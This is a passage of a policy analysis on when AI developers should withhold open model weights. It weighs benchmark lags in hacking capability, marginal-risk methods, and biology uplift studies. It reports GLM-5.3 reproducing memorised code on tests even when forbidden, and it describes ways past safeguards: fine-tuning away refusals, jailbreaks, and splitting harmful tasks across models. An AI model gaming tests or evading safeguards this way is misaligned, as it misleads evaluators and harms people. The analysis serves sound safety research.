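With h = 10 and b = 6 again, a substitute that is good at ordinary office work but poor at attacks might supply 80% of the benefit and 30% of the harm. Withholding the stronger model then gains 7 − 1.2 = 5.8 units a month, more than the 4 it gained with no substitute. If the substitute instead supplies 80% of the harm and 30% of the benefit, withholding loses 2.2 units a month. The existence of a nearly equivalent model can therefore be a reason for either choice, and a developer should check which tasks that model does nearly as well.

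### Routes to a substitute

A rival can train an equivalent model independently. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, and in August 2019 two recent Brown University graduates published their own version of the largest model, three months before OpenAI published the original. GPT-3 took far more computing power to train. OpenAI announced it in May 2020, and BLOOM, an open-weight model of similar size, was released more than two years later.

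Catching up on one skill can now take much less time than that. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and announced GLM-5.3 in August. According to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, the company built both on the same base model, the product of the first and usually most expensive stage of training. It attributed all the improvement to further training, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that some of these tasks involved finding software vulnerabilities. A rival that already has a strong base model may therefore need only a couple of months to add a dangerous skill.

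Distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers, can shorten the lag before another developer releases an equivalent model. If Moonshot trained Kimi K3 partly on answers from Claude Fable 5, as US agencies allege and China's government disputes, then Anthropic shortened that lag by selling API access. A developer that admits only vetted users might therefore expect a longer lag than one that sells the same model to everybody.

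Someone may also steal or leak the weights. Meta offered its LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and about a week later somebody posted the weights online for anyone to download. The leak immediately ended the lag before the model was publicly available, which a secret theft by a government would not have done.

Finally, a rival with an equivalent model must also choose to publish its weights. Axios reported that Z.ai considered GLM-5.3 so capable at exploiting flaws that it held the weights back for two weeks of safety work, while selected security partners used the model in controlled environments. Z.ai then released the weights, but a rival such as Alibaba, which now keeps its best models closed, might not. If a rival matches a withheld model but sells only access to its own, L continues.

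The lag ends when any one route succeeds, so several unlikely routes can together make a substitute likely. If three independent routes each have a 10% chance of success per month, the chance that at least one succeeds in a given month is 27%, and the average wait falls from ten months to under four. Real routes are not independent, since distillation speeds up a rival's training, but a developer that considers only the most likely route will still overestimate the lag.

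### Measurements of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

Most evidence about the lag comes from measuring how far open-weight models trail closed ones. A tester gives open and closed models the same tasks, finds the earlier closed model that did about as well as the new open one, and counts the months between their releases.

In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier in hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports results on 70 narrow tasks. The easiest suit a technically minded novice, while the eight hardest call for an expert with over ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts per task, each limited to 2.5 million tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write). The open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which had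 come out four months earlier. DeepSeek's open-weight V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

AISI also had the models attack simulated networks. One, called The Last Ones, imitates a company network of about 20 machines and requires 32 steps that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier even when new. AISI trusts these results less because it has few such networks and could not tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan.

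AISI concluded from both kinds of test that recent open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind closed ones, compared with 6 to 10 months for open-weight models from January to September 2025. It warned that this gap did not predict how soon open models would match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models that had made unusually large jumps in April. AISI also found that the open models were cheaper to run. A full run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.6 and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, so someone with a fixed budget could make nearly twice as many attempts with GLM-5.2.

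The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) estimated a similar gap for hacking and a longer one for general ability. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) combines many tests with a statistical method that estimates each task's difficulty and each model's ability from which tasks the models complete. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on hacking, a gap of four months, but overall it matched GPT-5.2, a gap of six months.

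CAISI's individual scores, in per cent, show how much the choice of test matters.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| School competition mathematics (OTIS AIME 2025) | 98.6 | 97.1 | 99.5 |
| Fixing bugs in public code (SWE-Bench Verified) | 75.3 | 87.1 | 89.6 |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench, private) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 80.1 |
| Building exploits (ExploitBench) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 57.2 |

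GLM-5.2 scored little more than a third as much as Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, although someone who saw only their mathematics scores would think the two models were already equivalent. ExploitBench gives a model 41 real flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, with the fix for each, and measures how powerful an attack the model can build from them.

Kimi K3 came next, in July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model scored 32% on ExploitBench, against 24% for GLM-5.2. On The Last Ones, it reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the most cyber-capable American models, and it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. But it never built an exploit that let the attacker run any code they liked, the most serious outcome, while the most cyber-capable models did so for an average of 20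 of the 41 flaws. Kimi K3 came close to the best American models for much ordinary work but was far behind them at building exploits, so it was the kind of partial substitute that can strengthen the case for withholding.

### Measurements of GLM-5.3

Within weeks GLM-5.3 had closed much of that gap. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports Anthropic's finding that GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, and Mythos Preview in 56. A difference that small could easily be due to chance. On a harder test that Anthropic made itself, GLM-5.3 took full control of a program's execution in 4% of 100 randomly chosen tasks, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 did so in none. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has argued publicly that such models are dangerous, so it had a reason to stress GLM-5.3's strength, but the result also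 makes its own restricted model look less exceptional.

In its 17 September assessment, which Kumari also describes, CAISI estimated that GLM-5.3 was about four months behind the American frontier on a combination of hacking tests. The comparison included some American models that only vetted users could access. Four months before GLM-5.3's release was late April, so the estimate is consistent with GLM-5.3 having roughly caught up with Mythos Preview.

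The research group Epoch AI reached a less dramatic conclusion in October. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that GLM-5.3 matched the scores closed models had reached 6 to 7 months earlier on Epoch's index of hacking ability. Counting back from August gives January or February, before Mythos Preview existed. By this measure, nobody had yet released an equivalent to Mythos when Z.ai published GLM-5.3.

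The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 multi-stage attacks modelled on real incidents. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that the model completed three at least once, Irregular's best result for an open-weight model. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate assessment with somewhat different tests. Irregular had seen a similar progression begin in closed models with GPT-5.2, released eight months before GLM-5.3.

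A model can trail the frontier and still be dangerous. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes how one such model, GLM-5.3, studied security fixes that the makers of the Firefox browser had published but not yet delivered to users. It worked out what each fix was for and built working attacks on six recent versions of Firefox, at about $1,000 each.

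On some measures, open-weight models trail the frontier by less in general ability than in hacking. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that they were about three months behind on its index of general capability. The average gap since January 2026 has been four months, which Epoch AI compares to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Lyptus Research made another estimate for hacking by testing models on 291 tasks with the help of ten security professionals. It found open models 5.7 months behind, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The estimates in months compare as follows.

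| Source | Open-weight models | Ability tested | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Leading models, average | General | About 3 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Leading models, average | General | 4 |
| The Decoder, on Lyptus | Open models to early 2026 | Hacking | 5.7 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | 6 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 |
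| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking, narrow tasks | 4 |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking, simulated networks | Almost 7 |
| Kumari, on CAISI, September 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | About 4 |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 |

### Why the estimates differ

Much of the spread comes from the choice of tasks. Open models do better on short, well-defined problems than on long attacks, where one mistake can make all the later steps fail. Axios reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, and beat Claude Fable 5. There was no lag on that test, but the same model completed fewer than a quarter of Irregular's scenarios.

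Tests also stop measuring the gap accurately once the leading models score near 100%, because open models can then only appear to catch up, even if the leaders are pulling further ahead. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026), for example, reported in May that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks in AISI's narrow suite. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* against judging all models by one fixed set of tests, for the related reason that every test is a product of its era.

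Testers can also create or erase a lag by trying harder with one model than with another. Lyptus found that GPT-5.3 Codex succeeded half the time on tasks that take a human expert 3.1 hours when it had a budget of two million tokens, and on tasks that take 10.5 hours when it had ten million. Lyptus also found that the length of task models can manage has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. At that pace, the larger budget was equivalent to about ten months of progress, which is more than most estimates of the whole gap between open and closed models. AISI made no special effort to bring out the open models' best performance and thinks that it slightly underestimated them. CAISI's scores on mathematics fell by 5 to 10% when it left out a prompt that Z.ai had supplied.

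Even scores on the same test may not be comparable. CAISI reported an ExploitBench score of 21% for GLM-5.2 in early July, and its joint report with AISI later that month listed 24%. The best American models in the joint report gained full control on nearly half of the flaws, whereas Anthropic recorded complete exploits in 14% of Mythos Preview's attempts. The testers probably used different models, settings and definitions of success. Comparing two models within one tester's results is safer than comparing scores from different testers.

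Models can score higher on a test by using code they memorised in training. Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In roughly 80% of the successful runs it reviewed, memorised code contributed to the result, sometimes by giving an early clue and sometimes only by confirming what the model had already found. The model reproduced code from memory even when Irregular forbade it. Irregular had seen closed models use memorised code too, so memorisation inflates scores on both sides and distorts the gap only if one side benefits more. CAISI's results suggest that one side does. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 at coding, but CAISI found it significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on a private test that no model could have seen.

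The choice of dates can change an estimate by months. Testers count from a closed model's release, but developers finish training earlier and rarely say when. If a developer finishes a model in January and sells access from March, and an open equivalent appears in July, the published gap is four months. The replacement lag is six months, because the developer could have published the weights in January. The estimate also depends on which release the tester counts from. Vetted users got Mythos Preview before the public got a comparable Claude model, so the public's wait between closed access and open weights was shorter than the vetted defenders' head start.

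A lag measured in months also doesn't show how large the gap in ability is. AISI estimated in February that the length of hacking tasks that models could reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and Help Net Security reports that the April models then beat that trend. At the February pace, a model four months behind can handle tasks a little over half as long as the leader can, and one seven months behind about a third as long. If progress speeds up, the same lag in months means a larger difference in what attackers and defenders can do.

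### From the open-closed gap to the replacement lag

All of these measurements were made while the leading developers were withholding their best weights. If one of them published its best model, the gap would vanish that day, and rivals could start their own training from the published weights. The gap therefore results from many developers' choices, while L depends on what the others do after one particular developer withholds.

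A developer also has to adjust the estimate for how its own model compares with the frontier. If open models trail the frontier by four to seven months, a company whose best model is three months behind the frontier should expect an open equivalent in one to four months, so withholding its weights achieves less than it would for the leader. A company whose model has made an unusually large jump should expect a longer lag than average.

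The usual method also leaves out closed models that no open model has matched, because it starts with a new open model and looks back for a closed equivalent. In July 2026 the published gap was 4 to 7 months, but Mythos Preview, then three months old, had no open equivalent, so its lag was known only to be more than three months. Leaving such models out makes lags look shorter and more predictable than they are.

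The gap also varies by field. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly, compared with four months for general ability. AISI says that its hacking results can't be used to draw conclusions about other abilities. A developer worried mainly about biological weapons therefore needs measurements from biology rather than cybersecurity.

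We also can't tell from a past gap whether rivals will keep publishing. Two companies, Z.ai and Moonshot, made the open-weight models that were best at hacking between June and October 2026. If Z.ai had kept GLM-5.3 private in August, the best open model in these tests would have been Kimi K3, which had not produced any complete exploits on ExploitBench, and the lag for Mythos Preview would not yet have ended. A new law, a security scare, a better way to earn money or the original developer's own release decision could change such a company's policy within weeks.

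For hacking, 4 to 7 months is a reasonable starting point for a leading developer, with some allowance for a much longer wait. Such a developer might judge that there is a 25% chance of an equivalent within three months, a 35% chance that it comes in the three months after that, a 25% chance that it comes in the second half of the year, and a 15% chance that nobody publishes one within a year. If substitutes arrive on average in the middle of each period, and the developer counts no more than 12 months, the expected lag is:

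0.25 × 1.5 + 0.35 × 4.5 + 0.25 × 9 + 0.15 × 12 = 6 months

Nearly a third of that total comes from the 15% chance that no equivalent appears, so the developer should examine that probability most carefully. It depends more on whether rivals will keep releasing their models' weights than on how fast they can train new models.

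## Estimating the harm that releasing the weights would add

The gain from withholding depends on h, the monthly harm that public weights would add to the harm from API access alone. Nobody can measure h directly, because it is the difference between two situations and only one of them will happen. Analysts estimate it as a marginal risk, which is the risk that a release adds to a stated baseline.

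### Six steps from a threat to an estimate

The usual starting point is a six-step method from Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues' *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They adapted it from computer security and applied it to threats including attackers using open-weight models to find software flaws.

The first step is to identify the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have. They range from lone hackers to state agencies. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, argues that before running any test, developers should describe the attacker's technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. If a test finds no danger from an amateur with a week, a funded team with a year could still be dangerous. According to Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open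 Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

Step two is to describe the risk that exists without open-weight models. Attackers have long used fuzzers, programs that feed software odd inputs until something breaks. An attacker needs only one good flaw, so a defender has to worry about all of them. Step three is to list the existing defences. Companies run fuzzers on their own software, pay outsiders who report flaws, and layer their protections so that one flaw is not enough for an attack to succeed.

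Step four is to look for evidence that open-weight models add to the risk. In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which malicious users had automated the search for software flaws with an open model. They also doubted that monitoring would reliably catch people who used closed models for this, because honest security staff make the same requests. Step five is to ask how easily defenders could respond to a new risk. Defenders could use language models too, and researchers had already used one to extend a popular fuzzer.

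Step six is to write down the assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues assumed that defenders would continue to have better access to the best tools and would pay to use them, and that better models would not change the balance between attack and defence. On those assumptions, they judged the marginal risk low.

Repeating the exercise today would probably give a different answer. GLM-5.3 can turn published Firefox fixes into working attacks, and defenders have had better tools than attackers mainly when a developer arranged it, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Kapoor and colleagues listed their assumptions, so readers can see which ones no longer hold.

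The same method gave the opposite answer for sexual images of real people made without their consent. This abuse is older than open-weight models, and one Telegram bot had used earlier tools to make more than 100,000 such images of women. But open image models let people with no special skill produce pictures of a particular person on a laptop or phone, and users can easily get around the safeguards. Kapoor and colleagues found considerable marginal risk and no practical way to stop the models from spreading. They thought it more promising to act against specially tailored versions of the models and sites that carry the images.

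A developer therefore has to estimate h separately for each threat and add up the results. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against their six steps and found six of the studies incomplete. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) calls an MIT study a cautionary tale because it did not compare the risks of open models with those of closed models or web search. An incomplete study leaves the size of the risk unknown and does not show that it is small. The method also covers only threats that somebody has identified.

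### How the baseline changes the answer

Suppose that criminals carry out a certain kind of attack at the following rates, which are invented for illustration.

| Situation | Successful attacks per month |
|---|---|
| Nobody uses AI | 100 |
| Attackers use existing open-weight models | 120 |
| The new model is also available through an API | 125 |
| The new model's weights are public | 140 |

Publishing the weights adds 40 attacks a month compared with a world without AI, 20 compared with existing open models, and 15 compared with API access. The value of h is 15 if the developer would otherwise sell API access, and 20 if it would otherwise keep the model for internal use. The figure of 40 is useful to a government planning its defences, but half of those attacks come from models that other developers have already published.

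The figure of 15 already accounts for the open models that exist today, so a developer that uses it as h should not subtract for them again. The developer still has to account for substitutes that appear later.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) estimates the baseline risk without AI for scenarios ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by a capable state, then estimates how much each risk grows if all the attackers make full use of AI. According to *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), baseline estimates draw on the frequency of similar past events, reports of real incidents, and expert review. This method works best for common crimes. It is much weaker for an engineered pandemic, which has no useful track record, and it does not apply in the same way to an AI system escaping human control, because that risk does not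 exist without AI.

The API baseline needs as much scrutiny as the open release. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that closed models are safe, because people get past their safeguards too. If attackers could get everything they wanted through fraudulent accounts and jailbreaks, the third row of the table would also be 140 and h would be zero. If the safeguards worked perfectly, the third row would be 120 and h would be 20.

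Developers do not always say which baseline they use. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* reviews their safety policies and finds them inconsistent about whether they compare a new model with the technology of, say, 2023 or with the most dangerous models already available. A reader who sees only "low marginal risk" cannot tell which comparison the developer made.

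### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tried to find out how dangerous someone else could make it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker who had expert staff, specialised data and millions of dollars' worth of computing time, but who couldn't train such a model from scratch. To imitate this attacker, they trained the larger gpt-oss model until it refused almost nothing, with little loss of ability, and trained it further to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking.

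They compared the result with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with o3, a closed OpenAI model. For biology they used a version of o3 that did not refuse requests, to represent an attacker who had got past its safeguards. OpenAI had already judged that o3 fell below the level it calls "High", which a model reaches in biology if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known threats.

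In biology, the altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on a test of tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that written instructions leave out, but did worse on OpenAI's other tests. The non-profit SecureBio ran four more tests, on which the two models performed about equally on average. The altered model was generally slightly ahead of the three other open-weight models. It was about level with Kimi K2 on tacit knowledge, slightly ahead of DeepSeek's model at finding errors in laboratory protocols, and clearly ahead of all three on a new troubleshooting test. On SecureBio's tests, it scored about three to five points higher than DeepSeek's model with web browsing.

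The extra training made little difference in hacking. The altered model never beat o3, and in simulated computer networks every model scored zero unless the researchers gave it hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the altered model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve three quarters of the professional-level hacking puzzles they used. That many attempts would be feasible for someone searching public code for flaws, but probably not for someone trying to stay unnoticed inside a company's network.

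Wallace, Watkins and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add a small amount of new biological capability without advancing the frontier, and this contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the weights. In the 2026 version of their paper, which appeared at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, they wrote that the "net new harm" from the release was limited.

Few developers test altered versions of their models. Wallace and colleagues did, and their comparison with other open-weight models was stricter than it had to be. They gave only their own model the extra training, so they underestimated what an attacker could get from the other three. If gpt-oss was only slightly ahead under those conditions, its real advantage was probably even smaller.

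The comparison with o3 is weaker evidence because it used a version without refusals, which the public could not access. A real attacker had to get past the public version's safeguards, on servers where OpenAI could see the requests. Using the unrestricted version as the baseline assumes those safeguards stopped nobody. If they stopped some attackers, releasing the weights of a model as capable as o3 adds more harm than the similar scores suggest.

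Wallace and colleagues also acknowledge that they may have underestimated the worst case. Their training data were limited, their tools were simple, and most of their tests used harmless tasks in place of dangerous ones. Chance alone could have shifted some results by several points. OpenAI was also judging a model it wanted to release, which makes SecureBio's tests more valuable. But those tests too measured answers to questions rather than harm.

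The difference between models can also be small when all of them are dangerous. Zhang points out that on the tacit-knowledge test, the best open and closed models scored within five percentage points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. In July 2025, a month before the release, OpenAI started treating a newer closed model, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology. Comparing with o3 was therefore cautious for an August release, but a developer that waited a year and compared its model with the latest closed one could report an equally small difference when both models were much more dangerous.

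### From capability to harm

The expected harm from a type of attack is roughly the number of attempts, times the chance that an attempt succeeds, times the damage a successful attempt does. Publishing weights can raise any of the three, and the increases multiply. If it raises the number of attempts and the chance of success by 20% each, expected harm rises by 44%. Test scores provide indirect evidence about the chance of success but no evidence about the number of attempts.

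Hong, Kleinman and colleagues measured success more directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). In the summer of 2025, they randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to two groups. One group could use the internet without AI, while the other could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with their filters for dangerous content switched off. Over eight weeks, participants worked alone in a real laboratory, with goals but no instructions, on five tasks that together model how a scientist makes a virus from its genetic sequence.

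Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three tasks at the core of the process, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). A difference this small could easily be due to chance. The group with AI did somewhat better at growing cells, where 69% succeeded compared with 55%, and did so about six days sooner. They also got further on average, and a higher share of them succeeded at 21 of the 22 individual steps that the researchers tracked. But the models often gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

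So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had expected 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. With the completion rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They therefore pooled the results of all five tasks and used a statistical model to estimate that AI multiplied the chance of completing the core tasks by 1.3, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.35. Since 6.6% of the internet group completed the core tasks, this implies a success rate of about 9% with AI, and plausibly anything from 5% to 15%.

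Tests on a computer had suggested a much larger effect. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on biology problems as those with only the internet. The two studies used different tasks, but the contrast suggests that a model can supply knowledge much more easily than laboratory skill. OpenAI's biology tests of gpt-oss also measured answers to questions, so they may overstate the danger from novices.

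The trial does not prove that publishing a model is safe. Real attacks are harder than the trial, whose participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory. But the participants were beginners using mid-2025 models that nobody had trained further for the task, and Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate. Trained biologists may gain more from the same model because they can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question.

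The trial also compared AI with no AI, which is the wrong baseline for h. An experiment designed for the release decision would give one group a model through its normal API, with all safeguards running, and the other group an altered copy of the weights. Comparing the groups would show how much of the effect depends on having the weights. To study a dangerous skill, the researchers could use harmless tasks, as Hong and colleagues did.

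### Monitoring as a deterrent

Public weights can also raise the number of attempts, because people who run their own copy leave no record with the developer. In the mid-2026 blog post *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe argues that this matters more than small differences in ability. A hacker using a closed model had to keep replacing fake accounts and knew that the developer was logging every request. Investigators who later found those logs would learn the hacker's methods, aims and targets. Saxe thinks this risk kept many attackers from using AI agents, and that GLM-5.2 removed it because a criminal group could run the model privately on eight data-centre chips.

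If logging deters one attempt in four, removing it raises the number of attempts by a third, even if the open model is no more capable than the closed one. Two models with the same test scores can therefore do different amounts of harm, and a study that compares only scores, as OpenAI's did, will miss the difference. Resold accounts weaken the deterrent but don't remove it, because requests still reach the developer's servers and can reveal a target.

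Saxe inferred the deterrent from attackers' limited use of AI rather than measuring it, and that limited use could have other causes, such as habit or the weakness of earlier open models. One commenter on the post was surprised that attackers had not already adopted DeepSeek's V4 models, and suggested that large models are hard to run and that the companies hosting them can also monitor customers. Attackers can, however, look for a host that keeps no logs. AI-assisted attacks rose in autumn 2026, but investigators would need to know which models the attackers used before attributing the rise to open weights.

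Deterrence also depends on the attacker. Spies and ransomware gangs lose a great deal if their methods and targets are exposed, but someone who makes fake images of a classmate may never think about logs. Releasing the weights should therefore add the most attempts among attackers who plan carefully and fear exposure.

Saxe concluded that defenders should have wide access to the strongest closed models, even if attackers sometimes gain access too, because the models' makers can monitor how they are used. This is an argument for broad API access over both publishing the weights and limiting access to a short list of vetted users.

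### The Concordia AI and Z.ai framework

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, November 2026) sets out a method for deciding when a release is too dangerous. Z.ai, the publisher of GLM-5.3, wrote it with Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety. The method assesses a release along four dimensions.

- **Enabling capability** is what the model could help someone do. For an open-weight model, Tse and colleagues measure what a well-resourced group could get out of it by training it further. They pay most attention to bottleneck abilities, the ones without which an attack would fail.
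- **Threat source** is who or what could cause the harm. For misuse, they distinguish ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams, and groups with resources like those of an AI company. The groups can't be judged separately, because a professional team can strip out the safeguards and post the altered model for everybody else.
- **Deployment environment** covers where people run the model, for what purpose, and under what rules and oversight. An API provider controls some of this. The publisher of an open-weight model has to expect every setting at once, from a hospital to a criminal's server.
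- **Societal resilience** is how well a society can withstand the harm and recover from it. It includes good cyber defences, checks on orders for synthetic DNA, and a public that is hard to fool.

The first three dimensions determine how much risk a release creates, and the fourth determines how much a society can absorb. A release crosses the threshold when it creates more risk than the society can absorb. A model that is too dangerous to publish this year could therefore be acceptable in two years if defences improve. Tse and colleagues also want a stricter limit on dangerous capability for open-weight models than for closed ones, because publishing the weights gives more kinds of attacker access and removes the developer's control over the setting in which the model is used.

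They sort models into three zones. The developer can publish a green model as long as altered versions would also be acceptable. It should release a yellow model in stages or to selected users, and hold back a red one. Z.ai gains attention and customers by publishing weights, so its agreement that some models should stay unpublished goes against its interest.

The framework covers more of the path from model to harm than a comparison of test scores does, but it provides no units or formula. Tse and colleagues ask for a "holistic judgment", so a developer eager to publish can rate resilience generously, and others have no calculation to check. Resilience also differs between countries, while published weights reach all of them at once, so a release that a country with strong cyber defences can withstand may still do serious damage in one without them.

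Its baseline is also a problem. Tse and colleagues reserve the strictest testing for open-weight models that exceed the best closed ones, and require less testing for a model that only matches them. But a closed model with safeguards is not a full substitute for someone who wants to work unobserved, so the first open-weight model to match the best closed models may add a great deal of harm. Their own argument for lower capability limits also implies this.

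### Small increases that add up

A rule that limits how much each release may add to the existing risk does not limit the total, because each release raises the baseline for the next. Suppose the limit is 5% and ten models come out in a row, each adding 4%. All ten comply with the rule, but together they raise the total risk by 48% (1.04^10 ≈ 1.48).

A LessWrong forum post, *marginal risk is bs*, adds that a developer can pass any such test by taking smaller steps, and that if ten companies each raise the risk by 1% a month, the total rises by about 10% a month. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, call this a "boiling frog" dynamic, and worry about it partly because some companies' policies let them relax safeguards when a rival does. Tse and colleagues also warn about it, as do Wallace and colleagues, who favoured publishing gpt-oss.

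One reply is to have every developer compare its model with the technology of a fixed date, such as 2023. The tenth developer in the example would then report an increase of 48% instead of 4%. This makes the total growth visible, but the tenth developer caused only a small part of it, and the other nine models would still be public if it withheld its own.

An absolute ceiling goes further by setting a level of total risk that no release may exceed. It would stop risk from accumulating past that level, but total risk is hard to measure. Williams and colleagues explain that catastrophes are rare and depend on circumstances, so there is little evidence for estimating their probability, whereas testers can compare two models directly. A ceiling also favours whoever publishes first, because early releases use up the allowance and a later, safer model may have to stay closed. A third possibility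 is to limit how much the risk may rise each year. This would remove the advantage of releasing in small steps, but the limit would have to apply to all developers together.

Each developer's contribution can also be small because others would do the same. A commenter on the LessWrong post gives an example about dangerous AI projects that also applies to releases. If three developers each have an 80% chance of publishing a dangerous model, the chance that at least one does is 99.2%. If one decides not to publish, the chance falls only to 96%, so each can truthfully say that its own decision hardly matters. But if all three held back, the chance would be zero.

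The marginal figure is still the right one for predicting what a single developer's decision will change, and using another baseline does not make withholding more effective. But a small marginal figure does not show that the total risk is acceptable. A developer should report both the harm that releasing the weights would add beyond API access and the total risk added since a fixed date. If the first is small and the second is high, withholding alone will achieve little, and reducing the total risk will require an agreement among developers or government action.

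### Combinations of models and numbers of users

Developers usually test models one at a time, but attackers can combine several. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) split harmful tasks into parts. They gave the difficult but innocent-looking parts to a strong model with safeguards, and the easy but plainly malicious parts to a weak model that would carry them out. The combination produced hacking scripts, insecure code, explicit images and manipulative posts at much higher rates than either model alone.

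A weak open-weight model can add harm when attackers combine it with a strong closed model, and no test of the weak model alone would reveal that harm. Some of the harm depends on the closed model, so offering that model through an API is less safe than testing it alone would suggest. The practical response is to test a new model together with the best ones already available, and to count only the harm it adds to the combination. Where attackers already have many open-weight models that comply with harmful requests, one more of the same quality will add little.

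Other harms grow with the number of users. A model that sometimes gives bad medical advice, or encourages someone who is suicidal, does more damage when more people use it, even if an equally flawed model is already public. Williams and colleagues point out that a second release avoids adding to this harm only if it exposes no additional people. For deliberate misuse, they say a second dangerous model would add no harm only if attackers knew about the first model, could switch to it easily, and gained nothing from using the two together. They consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely.

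A famous company's release can add harm even when an obscure equivalent exists, because it brings the capability to people who would never have found the other model. A developer can estimate the added accidental harm by counting new users and excluding those who switched from an equally flawed model. If an open-weight model gains two million users, and 1.5 million of them switched from such a model, the release exposes 500,000 more people. The developer needs to make the same count for API access, which may reach more people than a download that few can run at home. Publishing the weights could therefore add less accidental harm than launching a popular app.

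## Estimating what is lost when weights are withheld

The monthly benefit, b, should be measured against the same baseline as the monthly harm. If a hospital could save money by using a new model through its developer's API, the saving doesn't count because it doesn't depend on public weights. A benefit that people already get from last year's open models doesn't count either. Supporters of open release often quote figures for the value of open models in general, which can be many times the value of releasing one more model.

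### Cost savings and price competition

The best-known figure, $24.8 billion a year, comes from Nagle and Yue's *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (2025). They used records from OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes customers' requests to many models. In the summer of 2025, closed models handled about 80% of the tokens there and earned about 96% of the revenue. Closed models cost around six times as much as open models, which scored about 90% as well on a test of PhD-level science questions.

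For each closed model in each week, Nagle and Yue looked for an open model that was cheaper and scored better on a benchmark, then calculated what customers would have saved by switching. The typical saving was 71% of all spending, or $24.8 billion in a world market estimated at $35.1 billion.

A developer can't count this sum as a benefit of publishing its weights. The cheaper open models in the calculation already existed, and customers were not using them, so another open model might go unused too. MIT Sloan adds that the estimate excludes switching costs, which can be significant.

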